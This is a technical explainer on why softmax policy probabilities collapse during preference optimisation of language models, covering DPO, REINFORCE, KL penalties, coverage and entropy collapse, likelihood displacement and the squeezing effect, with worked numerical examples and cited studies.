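# Keeping softmax policy probabilities from collapsing during preference optimisation

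## What does it mean for a policy's probabilities to collapse?

Preference optimisation trains a model on judgements of which of two responses is better. Developers use it mostly on language models, after a first stage of training on large amounts of text. The model acts as a policy, which means that it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt and draws one at random according to those probabilities. Training raises the probability of responses preferred by people, or by another model used in their place. It can also lower a good response's probability so far that the model stops producing it, and further training then gets almost no information about that response. Researchers call this collapse, though they also use the word for other events. Proposed safeguards include lower limits on probabilities, penalties for drifting away from a starting model, periodic resets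 of that starting point, and limits on how far one update may move the policy.

### Softmax policies

A softmax policy starts from one real number per action, the action's logit. It exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum:

π(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)), where the sum runs over all actions b.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Two actions with logits 2 and 0 get probabilities 0.88 and 0.12, and so do two actions with logits 102 and 100. Because the exponential of a real number is always positive, no action's probability is exactly zero, but with two actions, a logit gap of 9.2 gives the less likely one a probability of about 0.0001.

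In this field, "action" can mean either a single token (a word or fragment of a word) or a whole response. A language model scores every token that could come next, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024, *Unintentional Unalignment*). Most of the theory treats a whole response as one action, while most training code works token by token. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. Any particular wording of a long answer is therefore rare even in a model whose probabilities haven't collapsed, so the quantity to watch is the total probability of all good responses.

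If that total is p, the policy needs 1/p draws on average to produce a good response, and N independent draws all miss with probability (1 − p)^N. A batch of 64 samples contains at least one good response 99.9% of the time when p = 0.1, 47% when p = 0.01, 6% when p = 0.001, and about 0.6% when p = 0.0001. In the last case, a trainer would need about 157 batches on average to see one. The policy may learn nothing from the batches without a good response. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) considers REINFORCE, the basic algorithm that raises expected reward by following its gradient. When rewards are 0 or 1, REINFORCE's estimated gradient is zero unless the batch contains a correct response.

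The problem would remain even if expected reward were computed exactly, by summing over every response instead of sampling. Its derivative with respect to a response's logit would be p × (the response's reward − the policy's average reward), where p is the response's probability. For a response that beats the average by 0.5, this is 0.125 at p = 0.25 and 0.00005 at p = 0.0001. The derivative is still positive at the lower probability, but 2,500 times smaller.

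A collapsed probability is a positive number too small to noticeably affect samples or gradients. There is no natural threshold, because what counts as too small depends partly on how many samples the trainer draws. A response with probability 0.001 will rarely appear if the trainer draws eight samples per prompt, but will appear about five times on average if the trainer draws 5,000.

### Training on preferences

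Each training example consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a dispreferred response y⁻. Most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model to turn these comparisons into something a policy can maximise. Under this model, each response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and y₁ is preferred to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. The response with the higher reward has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and a 95% chance if it is 3.

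In the standard pipeline, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it, developers fine-tune a model on good demonstrations, sample pairs of answers from it, collect labels and fit a reward model to them. They then train the policy to maximise the KL-regularised objective:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, usually the fine-tuned model that training started from, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy has moved from it. The weight β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. The penalty keeps the policy producing responses on which the reward model is accurate, and keeps those responses varied.

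This objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward and normalises:

π_β(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference gives the better of two responses a probability of 0.1, and the rewards are 1 and 0. At β = 1 the best policy raises that probability to 0.23, at β = 0.5 to 0.45, and at β = 0.1 to 0.9996. The formula also implies a minimum probability for every response, but it describes the optimum and not the path that training takes to get there.

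Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues avoid this by solving the formula for the reward, which gives r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards on the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel and the policy can take the reward model's place. The result is the loss of direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Write m for the margin

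m = log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)).

The loss on one pair is −log σ(βm). Its gradient raises the log probability of y⁺, lowers that of y⁻, and gives more weight to pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly.

The original form of DPO uses preference pairs that are fixed before training starts. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, contrast such offline data with online data, which the current policy generates as it learns. Iterative DPO falls between the two. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe it as alternating between sampling new preference pairs from the latest policy and running DPO on them.

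A response that becomes rare is harder to recover in online training than in training on a fixed dataset. A pair in a fixed dataset contributes its update however unlikely its responses have become, because the loss uses log probabilities and the gradient of log p does not shrink as p does. In online training, the policy has to sample a response before it can be compared with another. If one round makes a good answer rare, the next will probably contain no pair that could raise its probability again. But Calandriello and colleagues point out that with offline data, the policy may drift towards responses outside the dataset, where a low loss is no evidence of quality.

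A reward gives each response a single score, so it cannot represent preferences that form a cycle. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko et al., 2024) gives an example with three responses and three equally common types of people. Over the whole population, response 2 beats response 1, response 1 beats response 3, and response 3 beats response 2, each two times in three. The paper treats the problem as a game between two policies, each trying to produce the preferred response. The Nash policy is the one whose worst result against any opponent is as good as possible. In the example, it gives each response a probability of one third, and dropping any of the three would make its worst result worse. A policy that always chose response 2, for instance, would lose two times in three to one that always chose response 3. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello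 et al., 2025) studies the version used for language models, in which each player is also penalised by β times its KL divergence from the reference policy.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

The probability ratio is an action's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under a comparison policy, which has to be stated because it varies by algorithm. DPO uses the reference policy, while the clipped updates of PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, use the policy that generated the current batch. For example, if the reference policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.5 each and the trained policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the ratios are 1.8 and 0.2.

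KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio, weighted by the trained policy's probabilities. In the example it is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, here (0.4 + 0.4)/2 = 0.4. By Pinsker's inequality, which Tiapkin and colleagues use in their proofs, total variation is never more than √(KL/2).

KL divergence and total variation both change very little when a policy loses a rare action. Suppose the reference policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and training moves them to 0.9999 and 0.0001. The second action is now a hundred times rarer, so the ratio of its new probability to its reference probability is 0.01. But the KL divergence is only 0.0095 and the total variation is 0.0099, about the same total variation as moving a common action from 0.50 to 0.51. The KL divergence stays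 small because it weights each action by its new probability, which is close to zero for the rare action. With the two policies swapped, the divergence would be 0.036, and it would grow without limit as the action's new probability approached zero.

### Coverage collapse, entropy collapse and likelihood displacement

Huang and colleagues evaluate a policy by its response coverage, which is the average of 1/p over prompts, where p is the total probability of the optimal responses to a prompt. This is the average number of samples needed to draw an optimal response, so lower is better. A single bad prompt can raise it sharply. If p is 0.5 on nine prompts and 0.0001 on a tenth, the mean probability is still 0.45, but the response coverage is about 1,000. Coverage collapse happens when the probability of optimal responses falls to near zero during training, and it can happen while average reward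 rises. Huang and colleagues prove this for REINFORCE on a problem where the starting model's response coverage is at most 6.

Entropy collapse means that a policy's probability becomes concentrated on a few actions, whether or not those actions are good. The entropy of a choice is −Σ π(a) log π(a), which is zero when one action is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely. For a language model, it is usually measured as the entropy of the next-token distribution at each step, averaged over the tokens of sampled responses (*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, 2026). Most of the evidence on collapse comes from training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, rather than on preference pairs. In that setting, *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) identifies two harms: the model explores less,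 and the responses in a batch become so alike that comparing them gives little training signal. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) adds that models with more severe collapse are also worse calibrated.

A policy that has learned the right answer should give it high probability, so entropy can fall without anything being wrong. To distinguish this case from harmful ones, suppose a prompt has four possible responses: one best response with reward 1, two good ones (A and B) with reward 0.8, and one bad one with reward 0. Training starts with equal probabilities for all four.

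| Policy | Best | Good A | Good B | Bad | Average reward | Entropy | Response coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 1.39 | 4 |
| Settled on the best | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 1.05 |
| Settled on a good one | 0.0001 | 0.9699 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 10,000 |
| Split between two good ones | 0.0001 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.0199 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 10,000 |

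Average reward rises in all three outcomes. Entropy falls sharply in the second row, where the fall is harmless, and in the third, where the policy loses the best response. In the last row the policy loses the best response just as thoroughly but keeps more than half of its original entropy, so an entropy monitor alone could easily miss the loss. *Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains research agents on the outcome of long web searches, diagnoses collapse only when a sustained fall in entropy coincides with a plateau in reward. This rule would not flag a policy that is still improving towards the second row, but it cannot distinguish a plateau at the best response from a plateau at a merely good one.

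Likelihood displacement is specific to preference losses. Razin and colleagues define it as a fall in the average log probability of the dataset's preferred responses even though training has reduced the loss. This can happen with DPO because its loss depends only on the margin. Suppose y⁺ and y⁻ both start at 0.20, and training moves them to 0.10 and 0.01. With β = 0.1, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.58, but the preferred response is half as likely as before, and the total probability of all other responses rises from 0.60 to 0.89.

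Whether likelihood displacement is bad depends on which responses gain probability. Razin and colleagues call it benign if those responses are as good as y⁺, and catastrophic if they are much worse. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of the token "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 in the runs they averaged, but the tokens that gained notably were other spellings of the same word. The table also contains a benign case. If the dataset says that good A beats the bad response, the move from the first row to the second is likelihood displacement for that pair, because A falls from 0.25 to 0.02, the bad response falls further, and the loss improves. The policy is still plainly better, because "preferred" means only that a response won its comparison.

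The three events also differ in how easily a trainer can detect them. A trainer can detect likelihood displacement by logging the probability of y⁺ as well as the margin, and can estimate entropy from the policy's own samples. Measuring response coverage requires knowing which responses are optimal. On a mathematics problem, a checker can identify them, though this may take thousands of samples once p is small. For an open-ended request, nobody has a list of the optimal responses, so a trainer can't tell from the samples that a best answer has dropped out of them.

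## Why can training make the best action less likely?

Gradient ascent on average reward can lower the probability of the best action even while average reward rises. This can happen with as few as three actions, even without sampling noise or mistakes in the reward.

### The softmax gradient

Consider a single prompt, and suppose that every action has its own logit, which training can change without touching the others. Researchers call this a tabular policy. The actions could be whole responses. Write J = Σ π(b) r(b) for the policy's average reward. Raising one logit z(a) by a small amount δ raises π(a) by π(a)(1 − π(a))δ. It lowers each other probability π(b) by π(a)π(b)δ, since the total has to stay at one. Weighting these changes by reward and adding them up gives the derivative stated in the previous section:

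∂J/∂z(a) = π(a) r(a) − π(a) Σ π(b) r(b) = π(a)(r(a) − J).

One step of gradient ascent with step size α therefore adds α π(a)(r(a) − J) to each logit.

Suppose the policy mostly picks an action that is nearly the best, and take one step of size 1:

| Action | Reward | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.0500 | +0.007 | 0.0488 |
| Runner-up | 0.9 | 0.9000 | +0.036 | 0.9047 |
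| Bad | 0 | 0.0500 | −0.043 | 0.0464 |

Average reward rises from 0.860 to about 0.863, yet the best action becomes less likely. Its logit rises by 0.007, but softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits. For a small step, an action gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average change in logits, weighted by the current probabilities. That average is 0.031 here, so the best action loses probability, while the runner-up gains it because its logit rises by 0.036. The best action's reward exceeds the average by 0.14 and the runner-up's by 0.04, but the runner-up is 18 times as likely, so its logit rises about five times as much.

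The runner-up is above average only because the bad action pulls the average down to 0.86. As training makes the bad action less likely, the average rises towards 0.9 and the runner-up loses its advantage. Let u and v be the probabilities of the best and bad actions. Once both are small, a step of size 1 changes the runner-up's logit by about 0.9v − 0.1u and the best action's by about 0.1u. The best action starts to gain on the runner-up when 0.1u exceeds 0.9v − 0.1u, which happens when it is more than 4.5 times as likely as the bad action.

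Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, prove a general version for three actions with rewards r₁ > r₂ > r₃. The best action reaches its lowest probability no later than the first step at which π(1)/π(3) is at least (r₂ − r₃)/(2(r₁ − r₂)). If training continues in the example, the best action's probability falls to about 0.032 after roughly 80 steps, when the average reward has reached 0.896, and returns to 0.05 after a little over 200 steps in total. The threshold rises as the second-best action's reward gets closer to the best. With a second-best reward of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the ratio has to reach 49.5 before recovery is certain.

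A small difference in the starting policy can greatly slow training. Mei and colleagues ran exact gradient ascent on three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, using two starting policies that both gave the worst action a probability of 0.94. When the best action started at 0.05 and the second-best at 0.01, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. When those two probabilities were swapped, the policy first moved towards the second-best action and needed more than 7,000 steps to move away from it.

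### How the best action's probability controls the speed of training

If J were a concave function of the logits, a nearly flat gradient would mean that the policy was close to optimal, provided that an optimum lay within reach. J is not concave, and it has nearly flat regions far from the optimum. Mei and colleagues describe them with a non-uniform Łojasiewicz inequality. If a* is the only best action and J* is its reward, then

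‖∇J‖ ≥ π(a*) × (J* − J).

The left side is the length of the gradient, and J* − J is the shortfall in average reward. The inequality follows directly from the formula above, because a vector is at least as long as any one of its components and the component for a* is π(a*)(J* − J). When several actions tie for best, the sum of their probabilities replaces π(a*).

"Non-uniform" refers to the factor π(a*), which changes during training. If the gradient has length 0.001, the shortfall is at most 0.002 when π(a*) = 0.5, but it could be as large as 1 when π(a*) = 0.001.

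A better proof cannot remove the factor, as an example from Mei and colleagues shows. The rewards are 5, 4 and 4, and the best action has probability 2ε while the other two share the rest almost equally. The expected reward is 1 − 2ε below the maximum, but the gradient's norm is at most 3ε. At ε = 0.0001, the expected reward is almost 1 below the maximum and the gradient's norm is below 0.0003.

The inequality leads to a rate of convergence. For rewards between 0 and 1, J curves gently enough that a gradient step of size 2/5 raises it by at least ‖∇J‖²/5. Let c be the lowest probability that the best action has at any time during training. By the inequality, each step reduces a shortfall of D by at least c²D²/5. It follows that 1/D grows by at least c²/5 per step, so that after t steps

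J* − J ≤ 5/(c² t).

(The 5 is missing from the theorem in the 2020 paper, but it appears in the lemma used to prove the theorem and in a later restatement by the same lead author.) The dependence on t can't be improved, because for large t the shortfall is at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the reward gap between the best and second-best actions.

Mei and colleagues prove that c is always above zero, so a tabular policy with exact gradients eventually recovers. But they have no general formula for c, and the bound depends heavily on it. The bound guarantees a shortfall below 0.01 after 50,000 steps if c is 0.1, but only after 50 billion steps if c is 0.0001. A probability floor would replace c with a number fixed in advance, and later guarantees build on this.

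A uniform start avoids the problem. If all K actions begin with probability 1/K, the best action has the largest logit increase at every step, so its probability only rises. Then c is at least 1/K and the shortfall is at most 5K²/t, or 45/t for three actions. For a language model, K would be the number of possible responses, making the bound too large to be useful. A uniform policy over token sequences would also produce gibberish, so preference optimisation starts from a trained model that already favours sensible responses. Because that model's probabilities are uneven, it can make one sensible response far more likely than a better one.

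### Exponential delays when decisions come in sequence

The 1/t rate also holds when the policy makes a sequence of decisions, each affecting which state comes next. Here c is the lowest probability that the best action has in any state, and a uniform start no longer keeps c from falling. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs a decision process with at most three actions per state in which gradient ascent is extremely slow, even though the gradients are exact, the policy starts uniform, and training starts equally often from every state.

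Their process discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step, so that rewards matter for roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. For γ above 0.96, a large enough number of states |S| and a step size α below (1 − γ)²/5, gradient ascent needs at least

(c₁/α) × |S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ))) steps

to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07. The constants c₁ and c₂ are positive, but the paper gives no values for them, so the formula shows how the delay grows without predicting any particular number of steps. The growth is doubly exponential in the horizon.

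The main states form a numbered chain. In each one, the policy can stop and collect a reward of about 0.5, or move on to a lower-numbered state for no immediate reward. A third action also gives about 0.5 and nearly always ends the process, but has a small chance of continuing two states down. Moving on is the best action in every main state, but it is worth close to 1 only if the policy also moves on in the states that follow. Until the policy learns to do this, moving on is worth less than stopping, so the gradient correctly lowers its probability.

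In a state s far up the chain, the probability of the best action, moving on, keeps falling until the policy in state s − 2 has nearly converged. By then it is so low that it takes a long time to recover. Li and colleagues prove that, up to constants, the time to converge in state s is at least the time for state s − 2 raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring the constants, if state s − 2 takes 1,000 steps, state s takes at least about 32,000, state s + 2 about 5.6 million, and state s + 4 about 13 billion. Even the states at the bottom of the chain converge slowly, because the construction includes many copies of them and training visits each copy rarely.

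### Collapse from a good starting model

A long chain of decisions can cause an exponential delay. Theorem 2.1 of Huang and colleagues shows that a single decision can too, even when the starting model already gives a good answer often.

The theorem concerns a tabular softmax policy whose actions are whole responses to a single prompt. The base model's response coverage is at most 6, so it gives the optimal responses a total probability of at least 1/6. Training uses REINFORCE with exact gradients, a step size α of at most 1/5, and a KL penalty of any weight β towards the fixed base model, including β = 0. For every target ε up to 1/64 there is a problem of this kind, with rewards no larger than 1, on which the following holds. If the policy stays within ε of the best average reward from step T onwards, then at some earlier step t its response coverage had worsened to

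C_t = exp(Θ(1/√ε)),

and T is at least a constant times C_t/(α√ε). The symbol Θ means "up to constant factors". Ignoring those factors, 1/√ε is 10 for ε = 0.01, and exp(10) is about 22,000. Cutting ε to a quarter doubles the exponent, which squares the coverage figure.

Training on such a problem has two phases. In the first, average reward rises at every step while the probability of the optimal response falls from at least 1/6 to an exponentially small value. The gradient towards that response then almost disappears, as the Łojasiewicz inequality allows, and reward plateaus. In the second phase, the policy has to recover the lost probability through that tiny gradient, which is why T grows in proportion to C_t. The reward curve alone would show steady improvement followed by apparent convergence.

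It may seem odd that a KL penalty towards a good base model does not prevent this. With the penalty, the gradient for each logit is

π(a) × (r(a) − β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − the policy's average of the same quantity).

The penalty for moving away from the base model gives any response that has become rarer a bonus of β log(π_ref(a)/π(a)). But β has to be small, at most a constant times ε, because a heavier penalty would keep the policy too close to the base model to get within ε of the best reward. The bonus also grows only with the logarithm of how much rarer the response has become. At β = 0.01, a response has to become about 22,000 times rarer before its bonus reaches 0.1, and the bonus's effect on the logit is smaller still because it is multiplied by π(a). Huang and colleagues say the penalty has a significant restoring force "only after coverage has degraded exponentially". To fix this,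 they propose resetting the reference policy, which a later section examines.

Sampling 25 responses from the base model and picking the one with the highest reward is a much simpler way to solve the same problem, and it needs no further training. Each sample has a probability of at least 1/6 of being optimal, so the 25 include an optimal response about 99% of the time. REINFORCE started from the same model, but optimal responses became rare during training before their probability rose.

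Earlier lower bounds left other possible explanations for the delay, and Theorem 2.1 removes them. *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* (2020) also deals with exact gradients and a tabular policy, but the delay in its bound is inversely proportional to the best action's starting probability and to the reward gap. A starting probability of 1/6 would make the first factor mild. Other results depend on sampling noise, on parameters shared between actions, or on many-step decisions, as in the chain built by Li and colleagues.

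Huang and colleagues suggest that the problem extends to online DPO with a fixed reference, because a squared-loss version of online DPO has the same optimum as the KL-penalised objective. This claim is weaker than the theorem, since a policy can take different paths to the same optimum when trained on different losses.

### What sampling adds

In practice, training estimates the gradient from samples. In the simplest case, the policy draws one action a and receives r(a). The update then adds α r(a)(1 − π(a)) to the logit of a and subtracts α r(a) π(b) from the logit of every other action b. If all rewards are positive and nothing is subtracted from them, any action, however bad, becomes more likely after the policy samples it.

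In the three-action example, 90% of steps sample the runner-up, and each of them lowers the best action's logit by 0.045. The 5% that sample the best action raise its logit by 0.95. The remaining 5% sample the bad action, whose reward is zero, and change nothing. The average change is +0.007, as with exact gradients, but it combines many small decreases with a few large increases. If the best action isn't sampled for a while, its probability falls, which makes it likely to take even longer to be sampled again.

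*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) examines when this cycle becomes permanent. It uses an action's committal rate, which describes how quickly the action's probability approaches 1 if the policy samples it at every step. The rate is the largest power α for which the remaining probability shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^α, where t is the number of steps and α is unrelated to the step size. Ordinary softmax gradient ascent has a committal rate of 1 for every action. The paper proves that a method can be certain to reach the best action only if its committal rate for every worse action is at most 1.

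Two examples show where the limit comes from. If the probability of sampling any other action at step t is 1/(t + 1), the chance of repeating one action at every step is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, which is 1/1,001 after 1,000 steps and approaches zero, so the policy will eventually sample another action. If that probability is exp(−t) instead, the policy has about a 0.50 chance of repeating one action for ever.

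Natural policy gradient violates this limit. It rescales the gradient so that the factor π(a) drops out. With exact rewards, each step adds α r(a) to every logit, so the best action gains the most, its probability never dips, and the shortfall shrinks exponentially. With sampled actions, the method has to estimate the rewards of those it did not draw, which it does by adding α r(a)/π(a) to the logit of the one it drew. A suboptimal action drawn a few times in a row can then end up with nearly all the probability. Mei and colleagues prove that the policy has a positive probability of converging to each action, including the worst.

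They then show that the conflict between speed and certainty is general. It applies to any method that commits equally fast to the best action and at least one worse action, if sampling the best action every time is the surest way to raise that action's probability. Such a method cannot reach the best action with probability 1 if it has any chance of converging to a single action faster than 1/t. Extra information can resolve this conflict. If the trainer subtracted from each reward a number between the runner-up's reward and the best one, sampling the best action would raise its probability, and sampling any other action would lower that action's probability. Choosing that number requires knowing the best reward in advance, at least roughly. An easier remedy is to run the fast method several times and keep the best run, since the chance that all runs fail shrinks exponentially with the number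 of runs.

These results assume that the trainer observes each reward without noise, so they are optimistic for preference data. The guarantee of reaching the best action with probability 1 also holds only in the limit of endless training, so a method that has it can still remain on a plateau throughout any realistic training run.

### Shared parameters

A language model computes all its logits from the same weights, so an update for one response also changes the logits of others, unlike in a tabular policy, where lowering one logit doesn't change the rest. The simplest model of this is linear function approximation, in which each action has a fixed list of features, its logit is a weighted sum of them, and training changes only the weights.

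Even one feature is enough to remove the guarantee of eventual recovery. Suppose the best, bad and runner-up actions have feature values of 1, 0 and −1, with rewards of 1, 0 and 0.9 as before. With a single weight θ, their logits are θ, 0 and −θ. A large positive θ makes the best action nearly certain, so the policy can represent the right answer. But raising the runner-up's logit now lowers the best action's logit by the same amount. If the best action's initial probability is below about 0.28, exact gradient ascent lowers θ at every step and that probability converges to zero. If it starts above that threshold, it converges to one.

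Recovery is slow in the tabular case, but here the failure can be permanent, depending on the features and the starting point. Huang and colleagues place *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation*, a 2025 paper by Lin and colleagues, in this category. The paper shows failure in the limit but does not track response coverage during training. The failure in the one-feature example depends on the poor fit between features and rewards. If the rewards were 1, 0.5 and 0 for feature values of 1, 0 and −1, every gradient step would raise θ.

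### How much of this happens in language models?

The gradient formula is exact for any tabular softmax policy, and the conditions in the first example are ordinary: a common good answer, a rare one that is slightly better, and some bad ones left to remove. A model could easily be in that position on many prompts after supervised fine-tuning. The exponential delays, by contrast, come from problems that Li et al. and Huang et al. each designed to be as hard as possible. These problems prove that no general guarantee of fast convergence exists for these methods, but not that real prompts often resemble them. A team training a model would also seldom need the very small ε at which the delay becomes extremely long.

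Huang and colleagues illustrate the collapse on a small artificial problem. They expect it to persist in practice because their construction is so simple, which is a reasonable guess but not a measurement. They also leave open how the large probability ratios of long token sequences would affect their results. The studies of entropy collapse described earlier took measurements on language models, but entropy is low whether a policy has settled on the best answer or on a runner-up.

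A direct test would sample thousands of responses to each of a set of problems with checkable answers, before and during training. Coverage collapse would appear as a falling rate of correct answers on some problems while the average over all problems rose. If rewards are only 0 or 1, a tabular policy trained on exact gradients could not show this fall on any single problem, because its average reward equals the probability of a correct answer. Any such fall would have to come from shared parameters or sampling noise. The runner-up effect needs graded rewards, such as those from a reward model trained on preferences.

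## Why do preference losses lower the probability of preferred responses, and can the loss be bounded?

DPO can make a preferred response less likely because its loss depends only on the margin m. The loss falls whenever the probability of the dispreferred response y⁻ shrinks by a larger factor than that of the preferred response y⁺.

Suppose again that the reference policy gives both responses a probability of 0.20, and that β = 0.1. Three very different changes then produce the same loss:

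| Policy | y⁺ | y⁻ | All other responses | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.693 |
| y⁺ becomes more likely | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 2.30 | 0.585 |
| y⁺ stays the same | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 2.30 | 0.585 |
| Both become rarer | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.978 | 2.30 | 0.585 |

A policy that gives y⁺ a probability of 0.01 and y⁻ a probability of 0.00001 has a loss of 0.406, lower than any of these. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that, for any fixed probability of y⁺, the loss approaches its minimum as the probability of y⁻ goes to zero.

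Although the loss permits this outcome, training a tabular policy on a single pair never reaches it. The derivative of log π(a) is 1 − π(a) with respect to the logit of a, and −π(b) with respect to the logit of any other action b. DPO subtracts the log probability of y⁻ from that of y⁺, so the terms in π(b) cancel. A gradient step therefore raises the logit of y⁺, lowers the logit of y⁻ by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged, so y⁺ always gains probability. If training a language model on one pair lowers the probability of y⁺, the cause must be something a tabular policy lacks, such as shared parameters or responses made of many tokens.

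### When the two responses are too similar

By 2024, several groups had noticed that the probability of preferred responses can fall during preference training. They attributed this to limited model capacity, training on many examples, multi-token responses, or the supervised fine-tuning that usually precedes DPO. Razin and colleagues showed that this fall, called likelihood displacement, can occur without any of these. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, and trained on one prompt at a time with single-token responses.

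The preferred token's probability fell by at least 0.21 for every reported pair. When the two tokens had similar meanings, the probability often went to tokens with the opposite meaning. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" cut the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. These figures are averages over ten prompts, measured at the point in training where the drop was largest. Results were similar without the initial fine-tuning, and with IPO, a preference loss that aims for a fixed margin.

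Preference losses can lower the probability of preferred responses because of how a language model computes logits. The model represents the prompt and the text so far as a vector called the hidden embedding. Each token also has its own vector, called its unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product of these two vectors.

The effect appears even if each vector is a single number. Let the hidden embedding be h and the unembeddings of "Yes", "No" and "Never" be 1, −1 and −2. The logits are then h, −h and −2h. The log-ratio of "No" to "Never" is h, so training the model to prefer "No" raises h. At h = 0, each token has a probability of one third. At h = 1, "Yes" has 0.84, "No" has 0.11 and "Never" has 0.04. "No" is now 2.7 times as likely as "Never", but about a third as likely as it was at h = 0. Its probability falls because "No" differs from "Never" in this model by being closer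 to "Yes", so the update moves the model towards "Yes".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score. Let S⁺ and S⁻ be the sums of the hidden embeddings at each position in y⁺ and y⁻. Then

CHES = ⟨S⁺, S⁻⟩ − ‖S⁺‖².

The first term, S⁺·S⁻, roughly measures how much pushing down the probability of y⁻ also pushes down that of y⁺. The second, ‖S⁺‖², roughly measures how much pushing up y⁺ raises its own probability. If S⁺ = (3, 0) and S⁻ = (4, 1), the score is 12 − 9 = 3, a warning sign that y⁺ may lose probability. If S⁻ is (1, 3) instead, the score is 3 − 9 = −6. The derivation makes the simplifying assumption that hidden embeddings are parameters that training can change freely. Even so, the score identified the examples that contributed most to displacement in two standard preference datasets, while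 other similarity measures did not.

Displacement can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, and its refusal rate on the SORRY-Bench test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. This could happen when both responses in a pair are refusals with different wording. Lowering the probability of one also lowers that of the other, and the lost probability must move to other responses, possibly unsafe ones. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a supervised loss on y⁺. However, this leaves fewer training pairs, and the discarded ones may be those from which the model would learn the finest distinctions.

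### The squeezing effect

When training lowers the probability of an already rare response, most of the freed probability goes to the most likely response, and other responses can lose probability too. Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland called this the squeezing effect. Ren's *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) attributes it to "improperly applied gradient ascent", meaning steps that increase the loss on an example to make it less likely.

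Suppose a softmax over five tokens takes a gradient step of size 1 to lower log π(E), the log probability of token E. By the derivatives above, E's logit falls by 0.99 and each other token's logit rises by that token's probability. The table compares this with lowering only E's logit by 0.99.

| Token | Before | Only E's logit lowered | Full gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.704 | 0.810 |
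| B | 0.150 | 0.151 | 0.100 |
| C | 0.100 | 0.101 | 0.064 |
| D | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.024 |
| E (pushed down) | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

If only E's logit changes, the other tokens' probabilities all grow by the same factor, so A receives about 71% of the freed probability and no other token loses any. With the full step, A gains 0.110, of which only 0.008 comes from E and the rest from B, C and D. Those three lose probability because their logits rise by less than the weighted average of 0.51. Lowering A's logit instead would have raised the probability of every other token, with B rising to 0.20, C to 0.13 and D to 0.05.

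The gradient of a log probability does not shrink as the token becomes rare, so training can keep pushing E down at almost full strength, and each update further lowers the probabilities of B, C and D.

In DPO, the terms that raise the other logits cancel as long as y⁺ and y⁻ share the same softmax. In a language model, they share it only up to and including the first token where the two responses differ. Later tokens follow different text, so nothing cancels the gradient that lowers the probability of the later tokens of y⁻. Because the weights are shared, this gradient can also change the probabilities of other responses.

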